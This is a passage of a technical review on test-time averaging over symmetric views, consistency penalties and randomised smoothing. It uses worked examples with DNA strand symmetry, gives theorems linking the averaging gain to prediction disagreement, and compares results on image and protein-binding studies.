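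Such cases are common. Shanmugam and colleagues distinguished corrections, where averaging makes a wrong prediction right, from corruptions, where it makes a right prediction wrong. Averaging nearly always raised overall accuracy, but a little over a third of the labels it changed came out wrong for ResNet-18, a standard network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

### Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem

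For squared error, Elesedy and Zaidi replace the inequality with an exact result. Their setting is a target Y = f*(X) + noise, where f* is invariant and the inputs X follow a distribution that the transformations leave unchanged. The noise has zero mean and finite variance, and is independent of X. Then, for any predictor f with finite mean square:

error of f − error of Af = E[(f(X) − Af(X))²]

The right-hand side is zero only if f is invariant (except on inputs that never occur), so averaging strictly improves every other predictor. The theorem also covers equivariant targets, provided the predictions are aligned before they are averaged.

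The proof splits f into its average Af and a remainder that averages to zero over every orbit. Both f* and Af are constant on each orbit, so their difference is too. The product of that difference and the remainder therefore averages to zero, which means the remainder cannot cancel any of the error in Af. It only adds its own error, which averaging removes. By the same algebra, averaging over K independent random views gives, in expectation, 1 − 1/K of the improvement from full averaging, or half with two views and 90% with ten.

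Earlier theory had mostly given upper bounds on the error of invariant models. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that such bounds cannot rule out that ordinary training finds a nearly invariant predictor by itself, in which case enforcing the symmetry would gain nothing. To find out how much there is to gain, they calculate the improvement for linear regression with d features, n > d + 1 training examples, Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ²:

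expected improvement = σ² · a / (n − d − 1)

Here a is the number of independent directions that averaging removes from the space of linear models. With 30 features, 50 examples and σ = 1, the least-squares model has an expected excess error of 30/19 ≈ 1.58. If the symmetry is a reflection of one feature, a is 1 and averaging removes 0.05 of this error. If reordering the features never changes the target, a is 29 and averaging removes 1.53, nearly all of it. The improvement is greatest when the number of examples is close to the number of features, because the fitted model is then least stable. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the strict benefit to kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method with close mathematical ties to very wide neural networks.

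Class labels violate the stated noise condition because their noise depends on the input. But the proof only requires the noise to average to zero for each input, so the result still holds for the squared error of class probabilities. It does not hold for accuracy, as the two-view example shows.

The theorem also compares a predictor only with its own average. A network trained with a consistency penalty is a different predictor, and its error could be higher or lower than that of the averaged one. Elesedy and Zaidi therefore give a strong reason to average an already trained network, but not to prefer averaging to better training.

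### Probabilities, logits or votes

Test-time averaging can use the mean of the probabilities or the mean of the logits. For the promoter pair, the mean of the probabilities is (0.65, 0.35), but the logit differences of 2.20 and −0.41 have a mean of 0.90, which softmax turns into (0.71, 0.29). Averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of each class's probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits too, so the convexity argument applies to both methods.

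With two classes and two views, averaging probabilities and averaging logits always pick the same class. If p and q are the probabilities of one class under the two views, then p + q > 1 exactly when the two logit differences have a positive sum. In promoter detection, the choice between the two rules therefore affects only the confidence. A majority vote doesn't help there, because it ties whenever the predictions for the two strands disagree.

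With more classes and views, the rules can disagree completely. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, give an example in which three rules choose three different classes. The same thing happens with these probabilities:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View 1 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| View 2 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| View 3 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | **2** |
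| Mean of probabilities | 0.31 | **0.36** | 0.32 |
| Mean of logits, after softmax | **0.43** | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The vote doesn't take confidence into account, so C wins by ranking first on two views, even though its lead is narrow on both and B leads by a wide margin on another. Averaging probabilities selects B because of its high probability on that one view. Averaging logits heavily penalises a class for a very low probability on any single view, which all but rules out C and selects A, the class whose probability is not very low on any view.

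Li and colleagues report that logit averaging generally works best when all the predictions come from one network. On tissue patches, however, Chen and colleagues found that the average gains from the two means were within 0.01 percentage points of each other. Weighting each view by its confidence did slightly worse, and majority voting lost about 30% of the gain. The evidence favours either mean over a vote but gives little reason to prefer one mean to the other.

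*StableTTA* obtained its largest improvements by processing images in batches of 16, in which 92% of the images on average belonged to the same class. This setup suits bursts of photographs or video frames, where neighbouring images usually show the same object, but the improvements are not evidence about averaging over views of a single, independent image.

### Learned weights

Shanmugam and colleagues asked whether some views should count more than others, after noticing that crops favour small or off-centre objects. In one photograph labelled "palace", averaging changed the prediction to "dome". Among flowers, crops helped the network recognise roses by the texture of their petals, but often cut out the white stamen that identifies a bougainvillea.

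Their method learns one weight per transformation, or one per transformation and class, by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images. For this they used half of each original test set, keeping the other half for the final test. These are some of the accuracies with the 30 standard views:

| Images and network | No averaging | Plain mean | Learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 | 90.28% | 90.47% | 92.62% |
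| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 91.72% | 91.96% | 92.02% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 72.79% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 76.75% |

With learned weights, the small MobileNetV2 did better on flowers than the much larger ResNet-50 did without averaging. But the plain mean beat learned weights in three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. In a second experiment with 128 views, including changes of colour and contrast, learned weights beat the plain mean in nine of ten. The exception was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, where both the plain mean (73.41%) and learned weights (73.18%) did worse than the network alone (74.37%).

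Learned weights seem most useful when some of the transformations damage the input, because they can in effect remove those transformations from the average. On ImageNet, the method gave zero weight to the views with the strongest zoom. In the larger set of transformations, it also gave zero weight to changes of contrast and brightness.

There is less to learn when the views form a group and are all equally valid. Fixed unequal weights would also break the exact invariance. If the supplied strand of the promoter pair has a weight of 0.7 and its reverse complement 0.3, the averaged probability is 0.75 when one strand is supplied and 0.55 when the other is. Weights based on confidence avoid this problem because they do not depend on which strand was supplied. Chen and colleagues (2026) did not test learned weights, but their results suggest that a plain mean is hard to improve on for a true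 symmetry.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to small changes that an attacker might choose. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by altering an image so slightly that people see no difference. The possible alterations are infinite, so no average can cover them all. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead averages over random noise and proves that no alteration below a certain size can change the result.

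The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives this class. If p is above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change to the input whose length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

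To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the worst classifier that still gives the top class a probability of p under noise. This classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half exactly when r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network.

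Unlike with exact invariance, the underlying probabilities still vary with the input, but too slowly for the winning class to change inside the radius. The guarantee is also statistical, because a finite number of noisy copies can only give an estimate of p. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to find a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on their graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%.

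More noise gives larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, accuracy without an attack was 67%, and 49% of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy without an attack fell to 44%, and 12% of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 3.

### A penalty that helps the average

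Smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. That is data augmentation, and it leaves the votes divided on many images. Since the radius grows with the share of votes for the winning class, a penalty on disagreement between noisy copies should enlarge it. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, added such a penalty:

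training loss = mean of [ℓ(f(x + noise), y) + λ · H(f̄(x), f(x + noise))]

f̄(x) is the mean prediction over the noisy copies, and H is the cross-entropy with f̄(x) in place of the label. This equals the KL divergence from f̄(x) to each prediction plus the entropy of f̄(x), so it rewards confidence as well as agreement. Jeong and Shin found that with KL or squared error alone, a large λ often pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for every class. Two noisy copies per image were usually enough.

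They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With σ = 0.5, these shares of the test images were correctly classified with at least the stated radius:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copies only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
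| Penalty, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |

At λ = 10, the penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point and raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by 14 points. Doubling λ lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly six more points, but the average certified radius still rises. In a test on handwritten digits, setting λ to 40 often gave every input the largest certifiable radius, even when accuracy had fallen to chance.

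*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) explains why the average radius can mislead. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, so the average mainly reflects extra certainty on easy images. Sun and colleagues compared several training methods, including Jeong and Shin's, with plain training on noisy copies, and found that all of them did worse on hard images. They also reached the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. The gains at fixed radii in the table do not depend on the average radius, but they also come with worse results on hard images.

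### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification, because it works with large networks of any design. The main obstacle is still how many runs it needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reviews attempts to reduce the number of runs, such as choosing the number of samples separately for each input, or training a second model to predict the vote counts. The second approach is faster but loses the formal guarantee.

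*LipNeXt* (2026) instead scales up networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change with the input, which gives a certificate without sampling. It raises a second objection to smoothing, which is that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, and lowering the rate takes still more samples.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a faster test that gives a weaker guarantee, and uses a set of unlabelled inputs to set the test's strictness. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each. With the faster test, 56% passed with 51 runs each, 50 to choose the label and one to check it. Using ordinary smoothing only for the images that failed the test raised the share to 72%, at an average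 of 829 runs per image. The test limits wrongly passed predictions to an average of 5% of inputs, so it offers no guarantee for any particular image.

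## How the averaging gain and the consistency penalty are linked

Averaging lowers the loss only when the views disagree, and the consistency penalty reduces that same disagreement. With squared error the link is exact. Let a and b be the aligned predictions for two views, and y the correct value. Write m = (a + b)/2 for their mean and d = (a − b)/2 for half the gap between them, so that a = m + d and b = m − d. Then

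½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² = ½(m − y + d)² + ½(m − y − d)² = (m − y)² + d²

because the terms 2d(m − y) and −2d(m − y) cancel. The left-hand side is the average loss of the two views and (m − y)² is the loss of their average, so

average loss − loss of the average = d² = ¼(a − b)²

The right-hand side is a squared-error consistency penalty with a weight of one quarter. In the promoter pair, if the sequence contains a promoter, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185. The mean probability, 0.65, has a squared error of 0.1225. The gain is therefore 0.0625, a quarter of the squared difference between the two probabilities (0.5²). If there is no promoter, both losses are higher (0.485 and 0.4225), but the gain is still 0.0625.

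With more than two views, the gain is the variance of the predictions around their mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this formula to Krogh and Vedelsby, who derived it in 1994 for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024) applies the same reasoning to views of one input.

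Elesedy and Zaidi split a predictor into a symmetric part, which is its average over the orbit, and an anti-symmetric part, which is the remainder. With two views, the remainder is d on one view and −d on the other, where d is half the difference between the two predictions. Averaging removes the remainder at inference, while a squared consistency penalty shrinks it during training. Because both parts depend on the same weights, training with the penalty also changes the symmetric part, which may improve or worsen it.

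All this compares the averaged prediction with the average view. For a user who would otherwise rely on a alone, averaging changes the squared error by

½[(b − y)² − (a − y)²] − ¼(a − b)²

so the disagreement has to make up for half of any extra error on the second view. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) derives this for classifiers that output only +1 or −1. If the error rate is 10% on original images and 14% on transformed ones, averaging lowers this loss only when more than 8% of predictions flip. But the loss counts a split vote as a quarter of an error. Breaking ties at random would make it half an error, and averaging two hard votes would then never beat the average view.

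### Cross-entropy with averaged logits

For two predictions p and q, averaging the logits gives the rescaled geometric mean

rᵢ = √(pᵢqᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σ √(pⱼqⱼ)

If y is the true class, the loss of this averaged prediction is

−ln r_y = ½(−ln p_y) + ½(−ln q_y) + ln Z

The first two terms are the average loss, so

average loss − loss of the average = −ln Z = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The gain does not depend on the label. It is the Bhattacharyya distance between p and q, which is zero only when they are identical. For the promoter pair, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 and √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.245, so the gain is −ln 0.845 ≈ 0.168. The table lists the gain for both possible labels as a check, along with the results of averaging probabilities. The gains are calculated from unrounded losses.

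| | Promoter | No promoter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss of the two views | 0.511 | 1.407 |
| Loss after averaging logits | 0.342 | 1.238 |
| Gain from averaging logits | **0.168** | **0.168** |
| Loss after averaging probabilities | 0.431 | 1.050 |
| Gain from averaging probabilities | **0.080** | **0.357** |

Wood and colleagues prove that the gain does not depend on the label for a family of losses, if the type of average matches the loss. The matching average is the ordinary mean for squared error, the rescaled geometric mean for cross-entropy, and the plain geometric mean for the Poisson loss used with counts.

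The gain is not the same function as symmetric KL, but the two are closely tied. For small disagreements the gain is one eighth of symmetric KL, and it can never exceed one quarter. The upper limit follows from the convexity of −ln:

−ln Σ pᵢ√(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ −Σ pᵢ ln √(qᵢ/pᵢ) = ½ KL(p‖q)

The same inequality holds with p and q swapped, and averaging the two gives an upper bound of a quarter of the symmetric KL. For the promoter pair, one eighth of the symmetric KL of 1.301 is 0.163, close to the true gain of 0.168. Logit averaging can therefore gain little if training has made the symmetric KL small.

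### Averaged probabilities

The mean of the probabilities does not match cross-entropy in this sense, and its gain depends on the label:

gain = ln [ ½(p_y + q_y) / √(p_y q_y) ]

This gain is the logarithm of the ordinary mean of the two probabilities of the true class divided by their geometric mean, so it is never negative. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. In the promoter pair, that ratio is 2.25 for "promoter" and 6 for "no promoter", which gives gains of 0.080 and 0.357. Botev and colleagues note that neither averaging probabilities nor averaging logits always has the lower loss. For sequences with this pair of predictions, averaging logits is better if more than about 68% of them contain promoters. If the share is 65%, as the averaged probability implies, the expected gain is 0.177 from averaging probabilities and almost the same from averaging logits.

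The gain from averaging probabilities and the consistency penalty can differ greatly on a single input when both views are confidently wrong. Suppose the two views give the true class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. The symmetric KL penalty is only 0.02, because the probabilities hardly differ in absolute terms, but averaging them gives a loss 0.55 lower than the mean of the two views' losses. A small penalty therefore limits the gain from averaging logits on every input, but limits the gain from averaging probabilities only on typical inputs.

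There is no such formula for accuracy. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever the rule for combining predictions, the change in the error rate depends on the labels, so nobody can work out from the disagreement alone how much accuracy averaging will add.

### What a consistent network has left to gain

Because averaging does not change a consistent network, the benefits of the two remedies overlap, and a network trained with a strong penalty should gain less from averaging than one trained without it. A smaller gain is not an improvement in itself, though. Rearranging the formula shows why:

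average loss = loss of the average + disagreement

Training can reduce the disagreement in the promoter pair to zero in several ways, with different effects on the average loss. If both predictions move to their logit average of 0.71, the average loss falls from 0.51 to 0.34, and a single run is then as good as averaging was before. If both move to 0.6, the average loss stays at 0.51, because the loss of the average rises by as much as the disagreement falls. If both move to 0.4, the average loss rises to 0.92.

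A large averaging gain can also mean that the individual predictions are weak. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units each to ensembles of networks with 100 on handwritten digits. The smaller networks disagreed much more, so averaging reduced their loss more, but the ensemble of larger networks still had the lower loss because its members were better individually.

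### The penalty hidden in data augmentation

The augmentation loss is the average loss over the views, so the same formula applies to it:

augmentation loss = loss of the averaged prediction + 1 × disagreement

Training on every view therefore already includes a disagreement penalty with a weight of one. Drawing one view at random per step gives the same objective on average, with more noise. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives this structure for linear classifiers on fixed features by expanding the augmentation loss around the average features of all the views. The leading term is the loss on those average features, and the next is the variance of the output across views, multiplied by half the curvature of the loss. For squared error and logistic loss, the curvature does not depend on the label, so this second term penalises only disagreement.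 In the promoter pair, the term is 0.174, compared with an exact value of 0.168.

This seems to contradict the earlier observation that augmentation never compares two predictions. Both descriptions are correct, because the comparison appears in both parts of the loss and cancels in the sum. The gradients on the promoter logits show how, with "promoter" as the label and logit averaging:

| Part of the augmentation loss | Original | Reverse complement |
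| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | −0.145 | −0.145 |
| Disagreement | +0.095 | −0.155 |
| Total | −0.050 | −0.300 |

Each total is half of "prediction minus label" for that strand alone. The loss of the average pushes both logits up equally, although only one strand's prediction is wrong. The disagreement term shifts most of the correction to that strand.

The hidden penalty in augmentation is substantial compared with explicit ones. Near agreement it equals one eighth of the symmetric KL, so adding an explicit symmetric KL penalty with weight λ raises the total weight from 0.125 to 0.125 + λ. Ma uses λ between 0.1 and 0.5 at a temperature of 2, which on undecided inputs corresponds to 0.025–0.125 at a temperature of 1. On those inputs, Ma's penalty is at most about as strong as the hidden one, though it is relatively stronger on confident inputs. Ma's penalty also replaces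 the hidden one instead of adding to it, because Ma applies the label to only one strand.

### What trained averaging leaves out

Trained averaging, which genomics researchers call conjoined training, keeps the loss of the average and drops the disagreement. It belongs to a family of objectives that differ in a single weight w:

training loss = loss of the average + w × disagreement

| w | Method |
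| --- | --- |
| 0 | Trained averaging |
| 1 | Augmentation over every view |
| 1 + λ | Augmentation plus a penalty of strength λ on this disagreement |

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) study the range from 0 to 1 for ensembles of separate networks. They also prove that below this range, the objective has no minimum if the loss can grow without limit, because training can always lower the objective by making the predictions disagree more.

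At w = 0, errors in opposite directions can cancel and remain uncorrected. If the correct expression level is 3, predictions of 10 and −4 average to exactly 3, so training on the average corrects neither. Jeffares and colleagues observed such cancellation in jointly trained ensembles on four regression tasks. Subtracting a constant from each network's predictions, with the constants chosen to leave the average unchanged, typically removed about half of the apparent disagreement. Removing some of the networks also worsened performance far more than it did in ensembles whose members were trained separately.

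When a single network reads both DNA strands, adding a constant to its promoter logit shifts the average, because the same constant appears on both strands. An added term cancels in the average only if it changes sign under the reverse complement. One such term is the number of As minus the number of Ts, which is 2 for AACG and −2 for its reverse complement, CGTT. Adding any multiple of this difference to the promoter logit leaves the average logit unchanged, so it does not affect the loss in trained averaging, but augmentation penalises it.

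Training on averaged probabilities instead of averaged logits leaves a different weakness, because it barely corrects the worse prediction. Suppose one strand gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. Augmentation pushes the second strand's logit for that class upwards with a gradient of size 0.495, compared with 0.011 for trained averaging. This supports Botev and colleagues' suspicion that a few confident views dominate the average.

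When an orbit is too large to average over in full, part of the hidden penalty remains. For squared error, averaging over K independent random views leaves 1/K of the disagreement, so the penalty's weight w is 1/K. With one view, trained averaging is ordinary augmentation, and with 16 views the penalty has a sixteenth of its full weight. This fits Botev and colleagues' finding that the views disagree more as K grows under trained averaging, but not under augmentation. Similarly, *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* reports that while a network was being trained on averages over random rotations, its loss without averaging rose.

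### Ma's theorems

Let Sf be the test-time average of a predictor f over both DNA strands. Ma proves that, for every f and every λ ≥ 0, the penalised objective is no higher for Sf than for f. Ma also proves that if the labels are symmetric and the task loss is strictly convex, every global minimiser of the objective is consistent across strands. Ma concludes that the penalty "does not trade accuracy for symmetry at optimum".

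The decomposition gives a short proof of both. Sf makes the same aligned prediction for both strands, so its penalty is zero. If both strands of every sequence are equally likely to occur with the same label, the expected task loss of f equals its average loss over the two strands. Therefore

objective of f − objective of Sf = expected disagreement + λ × expected penalty

Neither term on the right can be negative. For the promoter pair at λ = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, averaging logits lowers the objective from 0.64 to 0.34. The averaging gain accounts for 0.17 of this reduction and the consistency penalty for 0.13. A global minimiser must be consistent, because averaging the logits of an inconsistent one would lower the objective further.

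This proof needs weaker assumptions than Ma's. Ma requires the penalty to be convex in the network's raw outputs, which are logits for a classifier, and states that all the proposed penalties satisfy this, but symmetric KL does not. Between an undecided prediction, (0.5, 0.5), and predictions whose two logits differ by 2, 4 and 6, the symmetric KL is 0.76, 1.93 and 2.99. If it were convex, the middle value could be at most 1.87, the average of the other two. The theorems still hold because the penalty on Sf is zero whatever the shape of D, so only the task loss has to be convex in the quantity that the user averages. With cross-entropy, the first theorem therefore covers averages of logits and of probabilities. Strict convexity matters only at λ = 0, since any positive λ rules out an inconsistent minimiser.

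The condition on the data is harder to drop. If a dataset lists every promoter in the reading direction of its gene, the two strands are not equally likely. If users supply only the original strand of the promoter pair, the objective is 0.24 for the network and 0.34 for its average, so averaging makes the objective worse. The same happens in a training set that contains one strand of each sequence, even if both strands are equally common in nature, because Ma's theorems concern expectations over the whole population.

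A flexible network trained on a finite set can also give consistent predictions across transformations of every training sequence but inconsistent predictions across transformations of new ones. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, a network trained with augmentation on rotated handwritten digits became steadily more consistent across rotations of new digits, but less consistent across rotations of clothing images. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this growing inconsistency on unfamiliar data as a form of overfitting. A consistency penalty computed on the same digits would also not directly constrain predictions on the clothing images.

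Another gap is that Ma's proof compares a minimiser with its own average, which a network of fixed size may be unable to represent. In that case, the best network of that size could be inconsistent. The theorems also do not imply that training will find a global minimiser, or even come close to one.

Two other papers analyse training itself. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) combines augmentation with a penalty on the part of the weights that breaks the symmetry. It proves that, from any starting point, a strong enough penalty makes an idealised, continuous form of training converge exponentially fast to an equivariant network. The required strength depends on the starting point, and the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting network is accurate. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) needs no explicit penalty.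 It shows that if the random initial weights have a symmetric distribution and the architecture is compatible with the symmetry, the mean prediction over all initialisations is equivariant at every moment of training, although any single network can still give different answers for the two strands.

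## Which predicts better in direct comparisons

Three studies test the two remedies, or close relatives of them, side by side. Botev and colleagues classified photographs, Zhou and colleagues predicted where proteins bind to DNA, and Ma fine-tuned large pretrained DNA models. Their recommendations conflict, partly because they compared different methods:

| Method | Photographs | Protein binding | Pretrained DNA models |
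| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation, one run per input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Augmentation, then test-time averaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| No augmentation, then test-time averaging | No | No | Yes |
| Trained averaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency penalty, one run per input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consistency penalty, then test-time averaging | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry built into the network | No | Yes | No |

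Only the photograph study includes both a penalty and the averaging of an augmented network, so it gives the most direct answer.

### Photographs

Botev and colleagues gave the network several randomly cropped and flipped copies of each photograph at every training step. They compared three training objectives. The first averages the copies' losses, which is ordinary augmentation with several views. The other two average either the probabilities or the logits across copies before computing the loss. They ran all three with and without a symmetric KL penalty of strength 1, and tuned the learning rate and length of training separately for each objective and number of copies.

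These are the ImageNet accuracies of NF-ResNet-101, a large convolutional network trained with eight copies per photograph. A single run uses the central part of the photograph, and test-time averaging uses the mean probability over eight random crops and flips.

| Training objective | Single run | With test-time averaging | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged losses | 79.3% | 80.8% | 1.5 |
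| Averaged probabilities | 76.6% | 78.6% | 2.0 |
| Averaged logits | 69.6% | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| Averaged losses + penalty | 80.1% | 80.6% | 0.5 |
| Averaged probabilities + penalty | 80.4% | 81.1% | 0.7 |
| Averaged logits + penalty | 80.4% | 81.0% | 0.6 |

Without the penalty, training on averaged logits gave the worst results, even with test-time averaging. With test-time averaging, a network trained this way reached 75.7%, while one trained on each view separately reached 80.8%.

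The weight w that each objective puts on disagreement explains most of this. It is 0 for averaged logits and 1 for averaged losses, and with eight views the penalty adds about 2.3 to either when disagreements are small. Single-run accuracy rises from 69.6% at w = 0 to 79.3% at w = 1, then is 80.4% at about 2.3 and 80.1% at about 3.3. With a large enough penalty, the two objectives therefore give nearly the same accuracy.

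Botev and colleagues prefer a consistent network to an averaged one, and their results clearly support this when the averaging happens during training. For someone choosing between a penalty and test-time averaging, however, the same experiments point the other way:

| Images and network | Augmentation, single run | Penalty, single run | Augmentation, averaged | Penalty, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
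| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 75.0% | 75.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 79.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 81.1% |

The penalty columns show the best of the three objectives, which slightly favours the penalty. Test-time averaging with an unpenalised network still beat a single run of a penalised one in every row, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The penalty alone gave 44% to 73% of the gain from averaging.

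The consistency penalty and test-time averaging overlap in their effects, as the theory predicts. Using both gave the highest accuracy in two of the three rows, but beat averaging alone by at most 0.4 points. With averaged losses as the objective, adding the penalty lowered the averaged accuracy of both ImageNet networks, from 80.8% to 80.6% and from 79.9% to 79.2%.

The CIFAR-100 figures are means over five random seeds. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single training run, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points on ImageNet could easily be due to chance.

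Crops also differ from exact symmetries. A random crop tends to be a worse view than the centre of the photograph, and Botev and colleagues generally needed about four random views to match a single central crop. Accuracy kept rising as they added more. Some of this gain may come from parts of the photograph that the central crop leaves out. The two strands of a DNA sequence contain the same information, so averaging over them offers no such benefit.

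The penalty's advantage in single runs stayed about the same when Botev and colleagues made the CIFAR-100 network wider or deeper. It also appeared when they trained a newer network, NFNet-F0, with stronger distortions. There, the penalty raised accuracy with averaged losses from 81.3% to 81.9%.

Trained averaging was more sensitive to the type of network. In the main experiments it got worse as the number of copies increased, but an earlier study by Nabarro and colleagues had found that it improved. Botev and colleagues reproduced that improvement with the earlier study's network, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch). Averaged losses still did better than trained averaging on that network.

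### Protein binding

Zhou and colleagues asked whether a model whose final prediction averages over both DNA strands should also be trained on that average. They compared a network trained this way with one that learns from both strands separately and averages only afterwards, an approach they call post-hoc conjoined.

The comparison covered nine tasks. In three, the network predicts whether a particular protein binds to a 1,000-letter stretch of human DNA. In four, it predicts a profile of binding along a stretch of the same length in mouse stem cells, separately for each strand. The other two use simulated sequences containing known motifs. Each network was trained with ten random seeds, so chance affects the results much less than it would with single runs.

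Averaging after augmented training never did worse than trained averaging. It was best or tied for best on six of the nine tasks, including all four profile tasks. On those four, trained averaging often did no better than a single run of an ordinary augmented network.

The comparison is also well controlled. In the augmented training, each batch contains both strands of every sequence, so both methods train on the same data at every step. They differ only in whether the loss applies to each strand's prediction or to the mean of the two predictions.

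Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to opposite errors on the two strands, which trained averaging leaves uncorrected. The network may have relied on an accidental feature of one strand while missing the real motif on the other. It would then fit the training set well but do badly on new sequences, where the accidental feature no longer helps.

Zhou and colleagues checked the overfitting explanation by comparing scores on the training and test data. If trained averaging overfits, it should do at least as well as post-hoc averaging on the training data, but no better on the test data. If it is hard to optimise, it should do worse on both. The average scores on the seven tasks with real data matched the overfitting prediction. On the simulated tasks, trained averaging did worse on both the training and the test data, which does not match that prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that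 early stopping may be responsible, since it could have ended training before the network overfitted.

Averaging the logits for the two DNA strands gave similar results to averaging the probabilities. Taking the higher of the two predictions, as the early DNA model DeepBind did, was significantly worse than averaging in two of the three human binding tasks when the networks used the same rule in training and prediction.

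These results agree with the photograph experiments, although the networks, data and transformations are very different. In both, computing the loss on each view and averaging afterwards works at least as well as training on the average. But Zhou and colleagues did not test a consistency penalty, so their advice to start with augmentation and post-hoc averaging is not evidence that averaging beats a penalty.

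### Built-in symmetry

The same experiments included networks with built-in symmetry, in which each filter for a motif is paired with a filter for the motif's reverse complement. The second filter uses the same weights in reverse order, with the A and T weights swapped and the C and G weights swapped, so the network needs to learn each motif only once.

A network with paired filters can detect two motifs in a single run even if one is reversed, but averaging lacks this advantage. Suppose a network without paired filters has learned to recognise each motif in only one orientation. If a sequence contains one motif in the learned orientation and the other in reverse, the network detects only the first motif on one strand and only the second on the other. Averaging combines the two predictions, but neither run detects both motifs together.

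Zhou and colleagues also prove that a network with paired filters can represent anything an averaged network can, if it has twice as many filters. Half of the filters can compute the ordinary network's output for the supplied strand, and their partners then compute its output for the other strand. The sum of the two outputs equals the average, up to a constant factor.

Despite these advantages, built-in symmetry gave mixed results. It was best on two of the three human binding tasks and on the longer simulated sequences. On the profile tasks, it did worse than post-hoc averaging and was not significantly better than a single run of an augmented network. Zhou and colleagues suspect that networks with built-in symmetry are harder to optimise. Overfitting does not seem to explain the weaker profile results, because the networks' training scores were also not significantly better than those of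 post-hoc averaging. Changing the learning rate, the initial weights or the number of filters did not significantly improve the networks on real data.

Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier paper's report that paired filters beat ordinary augmented networks at predicting binding of the protein Max. When they raised the training limit from 4,000 to 8,000 updates, the ordinary network overtook the one with paired filters, which shows how easily a weak baseline can mislead.

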